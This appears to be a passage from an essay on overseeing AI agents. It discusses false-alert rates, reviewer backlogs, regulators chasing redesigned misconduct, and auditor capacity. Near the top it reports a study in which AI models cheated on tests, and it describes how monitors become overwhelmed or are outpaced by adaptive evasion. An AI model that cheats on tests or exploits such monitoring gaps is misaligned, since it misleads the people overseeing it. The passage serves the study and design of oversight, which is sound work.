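All this assumes that agents weigh gains against penalties, and real models may not. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* found in laboratory tests that a threat of review deterred only one of the models registered for the study, whereas a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. The tests gave the models no way to tamper with the logs, and a sentence that works on a coding test might not work over days of unsupervised activity. The result is still a good reason to state the rules clearly before designing elaborate penalties.

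The results also apply only imperfectly to companies. Nobody can set a company's objectives the way a developer can shape a model's through training, and laws limit how much a company can be fined. So an overseer has to rely more on preserved evidence and on checks the company can't predict.

### More alerts than people can read

Monitoring produces alerts, and people have to decide what to do about many of them. Suppose a monitor catches 19 of the purchasing agent's 20 fraudulent payments in a year but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the good ones. That is about 1,560 false alerts, or 30 a week, and only about one alert in 80 is a fraud. If the finance team can investigate 20 a week, it will have a backlog of more than 500 by the end of the year. Reducing the false alert rate to 0.2 per cent would cut false alerts to six a week, which would help much more than catching the twentieth fraud.

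The people being monitored can also adapt. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect harmful conduct and a company that can respond to being caught by redesigning the conduct, so that the regulator has to detect the new version. If the regulator invests enough, the company stops redesigning and the harm ends once the regulator recognises it. If it invests less, it may catch one version after another, doing more work without reducing the harm. The company can use AI to make redesigning cheaper, which raises the amount the regulator has to invest.

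This result is theoretical and doesn't establish how much is enough for any real regulator. But it is a warning against buying a monitor without hiring people to handle its alerts. Jin and colleagues find that when human reviewers are already at their limit, the rate of false alerts matters as much as how much the monitor detects.

Outside auditors also have too few readers for the records. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR's investigators had to ask OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and that their AI analysts were often too credulous.

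Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish their false-alert rate alongside their detection rate, because a checker can catch every fault by flagging everything. The verification company in their study had tested its own checker on 60 clean cases without a false alert. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, by the statistical rule of three (3 divided by 60). At 3,000 payments a week, that would mean 150 false alerts for somebody to read.
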